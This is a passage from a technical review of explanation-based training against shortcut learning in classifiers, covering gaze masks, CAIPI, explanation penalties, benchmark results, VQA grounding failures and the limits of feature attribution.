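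Gaze from a single reader raised the classification score (F1) by 1.9 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Pooling gaze from three residents raised it by 5.9 points, from five radiologists by 5.4, and from all eight readers by 7.5. Convolutional networks gained most, while a vision transformer got worse. Pooling likely helps in part because a single reader's mask hides relevant areas. One reader's mask keeps about a fifth of the image, while the eight readers' masks together keep 45%.

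However, the comparison with the no-gaze baseline is unfair, as Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge. They trained only the last layers of the baseline, but for every gaze version they first trained the whole network on chest X-rays. Training the whole network on the same 80 images without darkening them would separate the effect of this extra training from the effect of the gaze data. Darkening random areas would test whether it matters where the readers looked.

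X-rays from other hospital systems are a better test of reliance on spurious cues, because cues specific to the original system won't help there. On one outside dataset, pooled gaze from all eight readers raised AUROC by 4.2 points. On another, no pooled version differed significantly from the baseline, and gaze from a single reader lowered AUROC by 1.4 points on average. The radiologist whose gaze had helped most on the original hospitals' X-rays ranked last of the eight on both outside datasets.

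## Letting users correct a model's explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, the user corrects the model's explanations during training, and so doesn't have to foresee every cue the model might use or know exactly which features are relevant. By contrast, annotators usually draw masks before training starts, and eye trackers record gaze regardless of what a model has learned.

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, built this on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person labels. The program starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, and then repeats these steps:

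1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Select an example from the pool, often one the model is unsure about.
3. Show the user the example, the model's prediction and an attribution that explains it.
4. Ask for the correct label and, if necessary, a correction to the explanation.
5. Add this feedback to the training data or the loss, and train again.

The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out.

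### Correcting a model with altered copies

Teso and Kersting's version, CAIPI, explains predictions with LIME and distinguishes three cases. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label but does not correct the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant features, the user marks those features. CAIPI then makes $c$ copies of the example for each marked feature, changes that feature in each copy and keeps the label.

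For example, suppose three numbers describe a skin image: the lesion, a coloured patch and a ruler. All three equal the label in training. The model's score is 0.5 × lesion + 1 × patch + 1 × ruler, and a positive score means the label +1. On the image (1, 1, 1) the score is 2.5, so the prediction is right, but the explanation gives the patch and the ruler twice the weight of the lesion. The user marks both. With $c=2$, CAIPI adds four copies, setting each marked feature to 0 in one copy and to −1 in another:

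| Example | Lesion, patch, ruler | Score with weights (0.5, 1, 1) | Score with weights (2.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Patch altered | 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Patch altered | 1, −1, 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Ruler altered | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Ruler altered | 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both altered (not added) | 1, −1, −1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

On the original image, the cross-entropy is 0.08 for both sets of weights. Averaged over the original and its four copies, it is 0.29 for the first set and still 0.08 for the second, so training now favours the second model, which uses only the lesion. But the first model still classifies all four copies correctly, because each copy alters only one cue and leaves the other in place. It would fail only on a copy with both cues altered. Redundant cues therefore weaken this method too, unless the copies alter all of them together.

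Teso and Kersting explain geometrically why the copies help a linear classifier that maximizes its margin. The copies that determine the boundary all lie on the margin, so they have the same score. If two of them differ only in the patch, the weight on the patch must be zero.

An input-gradient penalty on the raw score would reach the same result in this example without copies. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalty is $1^2+1^2=2$ for the first model and zero for the second. But copies work with any model, including decision trees, which have no gradients to penalize. Like other training on altered inputs, they also test large changes to a feature, but they lengthen training and require replacement values. CAIPI allows random values, chosen alternatives, or values from other training examples of the same class. The last option fails on perfectly confounded data such as Decoy MNIST,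 where a swatch from another image of a 3 has the same shade, so the copy would still contain the cue.

### CAIPI's first tests

Teso and Kersting added Decoy MNIST's swatches to Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and gave a small network copies with randomized swatches:

| | No correction | 1 copy per image | 3 copies | 5 copies | Input-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97.8% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
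| Test accuracy | 48.2% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

One copy per image provided most of the benefit, and three or five copies did about as well as the penalty, but five copies made the training set six times as large. The experiment also didn't test the interactive part, because it applied the corrections to all the training images at once.

A second experiment did use the loop, on Ross and colleagues' colour images, where the corner rule and the top-middle rule each explain every label. The features recorded whether each pair of pixels had the same colour. The corrections had little effect on a support vector machine that penalizes squared weights. That penalty favours spreading weight over many features, so the model could keep using both rules. A version that favours a few non-zero weights relied mainly on the top-middle rule by default, but corrections favouring the corner rule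 moved it clearly towards that rule. Feedback on explanations may therefore have little effect if other pressures in training work against it.

The third experiment used the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. Corrections steadily improved the match between LIME's explanations and a list of relevant words. But the list, about a fifth of the vocabulary, came from a statistical feature-selection method, which can't distinguish relevant words from spurious ones. The result therefore shows that the model followed the feedback, but doesn't establish that it learned better reasons for its predictions.

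### The plant-disease study

Schramowski and colleagues applied the approach to detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed them on five consecutive days. This gave 2,410 hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, including some the eye can't see. They put all the images of each disc in either the training set or the test set, so that the network couldn't succeed by recognizing individual leaves. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

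The network reached 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. This seemed too good for such a difficult task, so the researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for the test images and grouped similar maps together. For healthy samples, the network used large areas of the leaf. For infected samples, it used the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

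A plant biologist looked at the predictions and explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this decision into a mask for every image, with 1 everywhere outside the leaf, and retrained the network with the Grad-CAM penalty. To test it without the cue, they replaced each background with a uniform colour, as Heo and colleagues later did:

| Test images | Ordinary training | After correction |
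|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With the second replacement, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one was still right most of the time. This is good evidence that the correction reduced reliance on the agar. But the corrected network lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have disrupted it in some other way.

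The researchers chose the penalty weight by looking at the explanations it produced, so the improved heatmaps aren't independent evidence that the correction worked. No weight from 0.1 to 1,000 fully corrected the network trained on ordinary colour photographs. The study used a single round of feedback and applied one rule to all images. It shows that an expert can recognize a wrong reason and a penalty can act on it, but it doesn't test a longer exchange between user and model.

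### Explanations and trust

Both papers also examined whether explanations affect people's trust in a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated model that was learning to classify 3-by-3-pixel images. Its predictions were the same in all three sessions, but the explanations differed. Without explanations, 6 students believed the model had learned the right rule. Eleven believed this when the explanations settled on the right rule, and 2 when they didn't.

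Schramowski and colleagues ran a larger study with 106 people, each of whom saw one version of a simulated model whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 30 images. Trust rose with accuracy among people who saw either no explanations or correct ones. It did not rise significantly among people whose model reached perfect accuracy but ended up with explanations showing a wrong rule. Correct explanations did not produce significantly more overall trust than no explanations, so explanations mainly helped people notice when something was wrong. The correct rule was explicit, though, and participants knew it from the start. No participant in either study corrected an explanation.

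### Choosing what to ask about

In active learning, users usually label examples the model is uncertain about, because those labels are the most informative. This is a poor way to find spurious cues, because a model that relies on one is usually confident on the examples where a user could see that its reason is wrong.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, argue that when the program chooses the examples, the explanations the user sees may make the model look better than it is. They propose showing the user a summary of the model's behaviour across the whole range of inputs and letting the user pick examples that challenge the model. In simulations, the resulting models were at least as good as those trained on examples chosen only by the program or only by the user.

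Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, compared uncertain examples with ones the model got right with over 90% confidence. Their 1,830 photographs from COCO each showed one person, whom the first author had labelled male or female. Each round of feedback covered five photographs. CAIPI altered the colours of everything outside the person's outline, the gradient penalty treated the same area as irrelevant, and a hybrid did both. The table gives results for one network, with Grad-CAM as the explanation:

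| Method | Photographs chosen | Copies of each | Accuracy | Attribution on the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 74.6% | 74% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 1 | 75.4% | 70% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 5 | 71.2% | 82% |
| CAIPI | Confident | 1 | 72.9% | 71% |
| CAIPI | Confident | 5 | 66.1% | 58% |
| Gradient penalty | Uncertain | – | 68.4% | 69% |
| Gradient penalty | Confident | – | 71.1% | 67% |
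| Hybrid | Uncertain | 1 | 70.0% | 66% |
| Hybrid | Confident | 1 | 73.3% | 51% |

Using photographs the model was confident about usually gave better results, as we'd expect if they expose more wrong reasons. The hybrid moved the most attribution off the background but slightly lowered accuracy. Satriani and colleagues write that CAIPI's focus improved with more copies, but with photographs the model was uncertain about, five copies left more attribution on the background than no correction. They also point out that CAIPI with one copy raised accuracy slightly, though the gain is about two of the 257 test photographs.

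The evidence that the methods reduced gender bias is weak. Satriani and colleagues found that 53.8% of the errors were on women without correction, and 52.0% were with CAIPI on confident photographs and five copies. Their percentages imply that errors on women rose from about 35 to 45 and errors on men from about 30 to 42, so the division became more even while the classifier got worse for both. The outlines also include clothing, so none of these methods discouraged the network from using clothes. No test set removed the correlation between background and gender, so the results don't show whether the network's reliance on background changed.

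Users can also save effort by giving less detailed feedback. Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand (2026), in *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance*, object that most methods for images collect complete masks before training, regardless of what the model then learns. In their method, the user looks at the model's explanations during training and marks a few points where they highlight something irrelevant. The program estimates the relevant region from those points, and later questions depend on how the model behaves at that stage. In simulations, this method needed fewer interactions and matched or exceeded the performance and explanation quality of methods that had the true masks from the start.

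### How well people give corrections

Satriani and colleagues, Moazen and colleagues, and Popordanoska and colleagues simulated their users, as did Teso and Kersting in their training experiments. A simulated user usually has access to the true mask, never gets tired and marks every irrelevant feature the explanation contains. Real people don't always agree on whether an explanation is good. For *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), five people rated each explanation of 1,050 predictions about scoring chances in football, and the researchers removed the explanations on which the raters disagreed most.

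*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which laypeople quickly adapted spam filters to their needs. But Honeycutt and colleagues found in 2020 that letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it. Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw a system do well at first later relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw early errors underrated it. If the order of examples affects people's corrections in this way, the feedback they give the model could be biased.

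Pesenti and colleagues tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier didn't exist, so the researchers could control when the boxes were wrong.

In the first experiment, each participant judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were right. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed the same. The order hardly affected the quality of the corrections, and participants' boxes covered about 76% of the face on average in all three groups. One small difference appeared on difficult photographs with wrong boxes, where the corrections of people who had seen many errors early overlapped the wrong box by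 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. Early errors seem to have made them slightly more sceptical.

In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated between them. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. The first session had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with the model in the second, and almost no effect on the quality of their corrections.

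So the order of examples is probably a minor problem for tasks like this one. The difficulty of the photographs mattered much more. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones. They also did worse when the model's box was wrong (69%) than when it was right (80%), partly because they only had to confirm a correct box. Simulated users with perfect masks don't make such errors, so experiments that rely on them probably overstate how well the loop would work with real users. It is unclear by how much, because no model learned from these participants' corrections. Deciding which part of an X-ray is irrelevant is also much harder than marking a face, since everyone knows what a face looks like.

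### Noticing a cue that nobody mentioned

The loop depends on users recognizing a wrong reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for models that identified dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. For a model that relied on the background, the median rating was 2 with two kinds of heatmap and 3 with a third. Most participants reported that the heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Users may not notice such errors in a model that relies on an irrelevant cue, since its predictions are usually right wherever the cue is present.

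A larger study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other group uninformed. These are the median ratings on the same kind of scale:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Cue-reliant model, uninformed | Cue-reliant model, informed |
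|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among uninformed participants, explanations lowered the rating of the cue-reliant model from 4 to 3. That suggests some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a doubtful user may not know what to correct. The only median rating below 3 came from informed participants who saw concept scores, which measure how much a class depends on a named concept such as a hospital tag. Someone has to think of a concept before it can be scored, so this method is least useful for cues that nobody suspects.

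Heatmaps can also suggest that a model relies on a feature it ignores. Adebayo and colleagues trained some models to rely on a text tag and checked that others ignored it. They then compared each model's heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, input gradients scored 0.71 for the models that used the tag and 0.76 for those that ignored it. For estimating a child's age from hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56. A user looking at these maps could easily try to correct a fault the model doesn't have. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly concludes that explanations respond to how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. Heatmaps can also miss reliance on inconspicuous cues. When the cue was a blurred background in the hand X-rays, the gradient maps of models that relied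 on it scored only 0.21.

The cue may also be missing from the image the user is looking at. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to use an artificial patch, but Grad-CAM did not reveal this on a misclassified test image without the patch. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to the most influential training images and the regions in them that mattered. Heatmaps do sometimes point to where an absent cue would have been. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on car pictures with a white marker in the top-left corner. On test pictures without the marker, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, perhaps because the network had learned to check there. A second type of heatmap peaked there only 56% of the time.

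Summaries of many explanations may be more useful than single heatmaps. Schramowski and colleagues identified the agar cue from groups of similar maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into labelled regions and tabulates how much attribution each kind of region receives across the dataset, which revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* automates more of the search by describing the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations. It clearly identified three of the four shortcut cues and raised no false alarms for classifiers without a shortcut. It described the fourth cue, wind, only as a continuous sound, so a user would still have to listen to the recordings to identify it.

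## Models that satisfy the penalty and still use the cue

An explanation penalty can be close to zero while the model still depends on the cue. For example, the model's output can be flat at every training example and steep in between, or the encoder can move the cue to a direction that the penalty doesn't cover. In both cases, neither the training loss nor a heatmap made with the penalized attribution method reveals the problem. Detecting it requires other evidence, which many published evaluations lack.

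### Six methods on three datasets

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on Decoy MNIST, the clothing images with the same swatches, and the ISIC skin images. The ISIC test set left out images with coloured patches. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs:

| | Decoy MNIST | Clothing | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without swatches | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
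| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for relevant regions | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Altered copies (CAIPI) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

All six nearly closed the gap on Decoy MNIST, three did so on the clothing images, and none raised accuracy on ISIC. The ISIC result is hard to interpret because changes in different groups can cancel out in the average. When Ghitu and colleagues split ISIC into groups, the input-gradient penalty raised the worst group's accuracy while lowering the average.

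The benchmark also measures how much of the marked area an explanation highlights. Its "wrong reason" score keeps the positive attributions, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and counts the marked pixels above a threshold $\alpha$, the average attribution over the test set:

$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\sum_d A_d\,\mathbf 1[a_d^+>\alpha]}{\sum_d A_d}$$

Here $A_d$ is the mask entry, $a_d^+$ is the rescaled attribution of pixel $d$, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table gives the score in percent, by three attribution methods:

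| | Decoy MNIST: gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | ISIC: gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Influence penalty | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
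| Reward | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Altered copies | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

(The 2023 follow-up prints 21.9 instead of 11.9 for the reward's gradient score on Decoy MNIST, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

The penalties on input gradients and on Grad-CAM each look best when measured by the method they penalize. With the input-gradient penalty, the Decoy MNIST score is 0 by input gradients but 32.1 by LIME. The network's answers can't depend much on the swatch, because its accuracy on random swatches equals that of a network trained without swatches. Some of the 32.1 may be an artefact of LIME. The LIME score of a network trained without swatches would show whether it is, but the tables don't include one.

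On ISIC, accuracy didn't improve, but Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the methods work. This evidence is weak when the score uses the same attribution method as the penalty. It is strongest for the Grad-CAM penalty, which also lowered the LIME score from 63.6 to 34.7. For the other five methods, the LIME score stayed between 58 and 67. A few scores in their table rose, such as the Grad-CAM score for altered copies on ISIC, although they write that every method lowered the score on every dataset.

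In two further tests, the input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the swatches, while altered copies needed many more. When the researchers trained a network normally for 50 epochs before adding the corrections, four of the six methods recovered its accuracy, but CDEP and the influence penalty did not.

### Masks in the wrong place

If a method works because people marked the right features, it shouldn't work when the masks are wrong. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by marking a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, where there was neither swatch nor digit. The table gives the change in accuracy from ordinary training, in percentage points:

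| | Decoy MNIST: correct masks | Wrong place | Clothing: correct masks | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +7.9 |
| Influence penalty | +20.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| Reward | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Altered copies | +20.0 | +0.3 | +29.4 | −1.2 |

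CDEP gained almost as much from the wrong masks as from the correct ones on Decoy MNIST, and two thirds as much on the clothing images, so its improvement here evidently had little to do with what the masks marked. The influence penalty failed in the opposite way, because its accuracy collapsed with the wrong masks. The input-gradient penalty and altered copies clearly passed this test.

The best-known failure of this kind is in visual question answering. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) used deliberately bad guidance to retrain two methods. HINT trains a model to rank image regions as people do, and SCR (self-critical reasoning) penalizes a model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. They made the guidance irrelevant by inverting the human importance scores, or random by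 drawing scores at random, either once or again in every epoch. They tested the models on VQA-CPv2, where the common answers differ between the training and test sets, so a model that answers from memorized frequencies does badly.

| Guidance | HINT: training | HINT: test | SCR: training | SCR: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
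| Irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, new each epoch | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Both methods gained eight or nine points whatever guidance they used, and the differences between kinds of guidance were not statistically significant. The models also succeeded and failed on much the same questions. HINT with human guidance and HINT with random guidance were both right or both wrong on about 91% of the test questions, compared with 84% for HINT and the baseline.

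Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as a side effect of doing worse on the training data. The extra loss disturbs what the model has memorized about which answers are common, and this helps when the common answers change. On VQAv2, where they don't change, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test the explanation, they replaced the guidance with a loss that needs no annotations:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(p,a)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p,0)$$

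BCE is binary cross-entropy, $p$ is the vector of scores for all possible answers, $a$ is the vector of correct scores, and $\lambda$ is 1. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the correct answer's. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training examples gave 48.9% on the test set, as good as HINT.

That result shows that the gain doesn't require human guidance, but it is weaker evidence that forgetting is the mechanism. If the second term applies to every example, the loss is lowest at $p=a/2$, which halves all the scores without changing their order. The improvement (48.2% in that version) must therefore come from the course of training rather than from the minimum of the loss.

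Human guidance improved HINT's explanations somewhat, but not its answers. With human guidance, the most influential region in 70% of HINT's correct answers was not among the three that people found most relevant. This share was higher with irrelevant or random guidance.

### Penalizing one cue can strengthen another

After penalizing a model for relying on the coloured patches in ISIC, Friedrich and colleagues found Grad-CAM maps that highlighted dark corners in the images, another probable cue. They count this as a benefit because the correction revealed a cue nobody had noticed. The finding also means a model can satisfy the penalty by relying on another irrelevant feature, as Rieger and colleagues' network did with rulers.

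A logistic model shows how reliance on the second cue can grow. Suppose a core feature and two cues all equal the label in training, and the model gives each a weight of 1, for a score of 3. A penalty then removes the first cue. To keep the same score, the other two weights must add up to 3, and weight decay divides them equally:

| Probability of the correct label | Weights (1, 1, 1) | Weights (1.5, 0, 1.5) |
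|---|---|---|
| Training example | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First cue wrong | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Second cue wrong | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Both cues wrong | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The correction helps whenever the first cue is wrong, but when only the second cue is wrong, the corrected model does worse than the original. A test that varies only the marked cue would not reveal this drop. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey on language models, cites a study in which mitigating one shortcut increased dependence on others, so the problem isn't specific to images.

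Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, found that regularization against shortcuts sometimes suppressed the core feature along with the cue, on both synthetic and real data. A heatmap with nothing on the cue is compatible with this outcome and with a model that still uses the cue.

### Better predictions without better heatmaps

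Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether models that generalize better also have better heatmaps. They built two sets of chest X-rays, each with a cue whose link to the label reversed at test time. In the first set, used for detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the training images with the condition came from one of two hospital sources. In the second, used for detecting pneumonia, 90% of the training images with the condition were taken from one of two viewing directions (front to back or back to front).

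They compared six ways of training. Besides ordinary training and the input-gradient penalty, these included GradMask, which penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and training only on images with everything outside the mask scrambled. ActDiff penalizes the distance between the network's activations for an image and for its scrambled copy. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell those activations apart, and trains the first to prevent it. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the mask and the most highlighted pixels, divided by their combined area, with integrated gradients as the attribution:

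| | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70 | 33% | 20 | 5% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 57 | 33% | 21 | 5% |
| GradMask | 74 | 50% | 49 | 8% |
| ActDiff | 73 | 58% | 68 | 2% |
| Adversarial | 68 | 32% | 62 | 5% |
| Scrambled outside the mask | 77 | 38% | 56 | 8% |

The ordinary pneumonia model had an AUROC of 20, below the 50 expected from guessing, so it was relying on the viewing direction. ActDiff raised the AUROC most, but its heatmaps overlapped the masks least. GradMask's overlap on pneumonia was among the best, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Better overlap did go with better predictions on synthetic images where the cue was a box in a corner.

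The difference probably lies in where the cue is. The box occupies its own part of the image, but hospital and viewing direction affect the whole image, including the area inside the mask, so a model can rely only on that area and still use the cue. Viviano and colleagues also suggest that a network that learns patterns inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it, which would make even a good model's heatmap highlight the wrong areas. Their overlap scores are less informative for the heart images, where the mask was just a circle that cut off the edges. They caution that their samples were small and the shifts extreme. The methods reduced performance when there was no cue to remove, with ActDiff lowering the AUROC for enlarged hearts from 93 to 63.

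### Hiding the cue in an earlier layer

A penalty on one layer's attention is especially easy to satisfy without changing what the model uses. Suppose a text has a relevant word with value $c$ and a cue word with value $b$. An early layer can write $c+b$ at the relevant word's position. The top layer can then attend only to that position, so its attention on the cue word is zero, but the output still depends on $b$.

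Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found evidence of this in classifiers of film reviews. They trained the top layer's attention to match words marked as reasons for the label, and measured agreement on a scale where a random order scores 50. Agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for the top layer's attention, but went from 58.5 to 58.4 for DecompX, an attribution method that follows each word's contribution through all the layers.

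A stricter version did change the other attributions. It penalized attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and required the explanation loss to be close to its minimum. Agreement measured with a variant of DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But the classification score (F1) fell by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of four outside collections of reviews, whereas the top-layer version had slightly raised it. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that stronger reliance on the marked words did not cause the earlier gains. None of these collections had a planted cue, and unmarked words in a review often carry real information, so the drop doesn't show that removing a truly irrelevant cue would lower the score.

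### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some attributions cannot answer certain questions about a model even in principle. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of reference inputs:

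$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[f(x')\big]$$

An attribution method is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

For example, take a single feature with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. The functions $f(x)=0$ and $f(x)=5x(x-1)$ are both 0 at both points, so a complete method gives the feature an attribution of zero for either function. But the second function has a slope of 5 at the input, while the first is flat. The main theorem generalizes this to any model class that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model in the class has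 both. In the worst case, inferring local behaviour from such an attribution is no better than guessing.

The theorems don't cover plain input gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorems also don't show that trained networks behave as badly as the worst case. But in experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at nearly every task. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images, where the features were single pixels.

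The theorem also has a limit that matters for explanation penalties, because it assumes that some reference values lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Someone removing a cue usually wants to know what happens when the cue takes its other value, which is among the references if they come from the training data. Suppose a cue is equally often +1 and −1, and the model applies to it the function $g$ from the section on altered inputs, with $g(1)=1$, $g(-1)=-1$ and a slope of zero at both. The input gradient misses this reliance, but expected gradients gives the cue an attribution of $1-0=1$ at $x=1$. If a model adds up separate functions of its features and the cue's expected gradients are zero on every training example, swapping the cue's values doesn't change the output. Completeness and linearity alone don't guarantee this when features interact.

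Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly on altered inputs. This always works with enough queries, but the number needed can be large. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 evaluations to have a 90% chance of detecting whether 5% changes in ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1%, assuming the output never changes faster than the input. If the cue and its alternative values are known, comparing each image with a copy in which the cue is swapped takes far fewer evaluations.

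### Several attributions, better guidance and constraints on outputs

One response is to penalize several attributions together, to make it harder for the model to satisfy the penalties while still using the cue. Besides the pair of penalties described earlier, Friedrich and colleagues tried three at once, on input gradients, Grad-CAM and influence. On Decoy MNIST, the wrong-reason score fell to 0 when measured with input gradients or integrated gradients and to 3.5 with Grad-CAM, but it was still 27.9 with LIME, which none of the penalties used. Accuracy was 98.3%, slightly lower than with the input-gradient penalty alone, so the extra penalties improved the explanations but not the predictions.

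Constraining the model's outputs has better support. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, answered Shrestha and colleagues with a method that combines four requirements, all based on human annotations of the relevant objects:

- The model should give the right answer when it sees only the relevant objects.
- It should be maximally uncertain when it sees only the irrelevant ones.
- Its attributions on irrelevant objects should be zero.
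- Its attributions should agree with the human scores.

On computer-generated scenes whose common answers changed at test time, ordinary training reached 36.8% accuracy, HINT's ranking loss reached 38.0% and VisFIS reached 43.8%. With random annotations, VisFIS scored 33.3%, below ordinary training. Its gains also disappeared with random annotations on two sets of real photographs, so VisFIS does depend on what people marked.

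The best model's explanations correlated with the human scores at 0.23, compared with 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.37 when the researchers used only the fourth requirement. Ying and colleagues found that agreement with people was associated with correct answers only where the explanation was also faithful, meaning that hiding the highlighted objects changed the prediction and keeping them preserved it. A model's scores on the first three requirements did not improve predictions of its accuracy under changed conditions. Ordinary accuracy alone correlated with accuracy under those conditions at 0.86, and adding the scores gave 0.85.

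Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the guidance in this field was too poor for a fair test. The models receive a list of objects from an automatic detector instead of the image. In their data, that list contained everything needed for the answer in only 30% of training questions. Matching objects to annotations by location also marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, of which only about 2.6 were correct.

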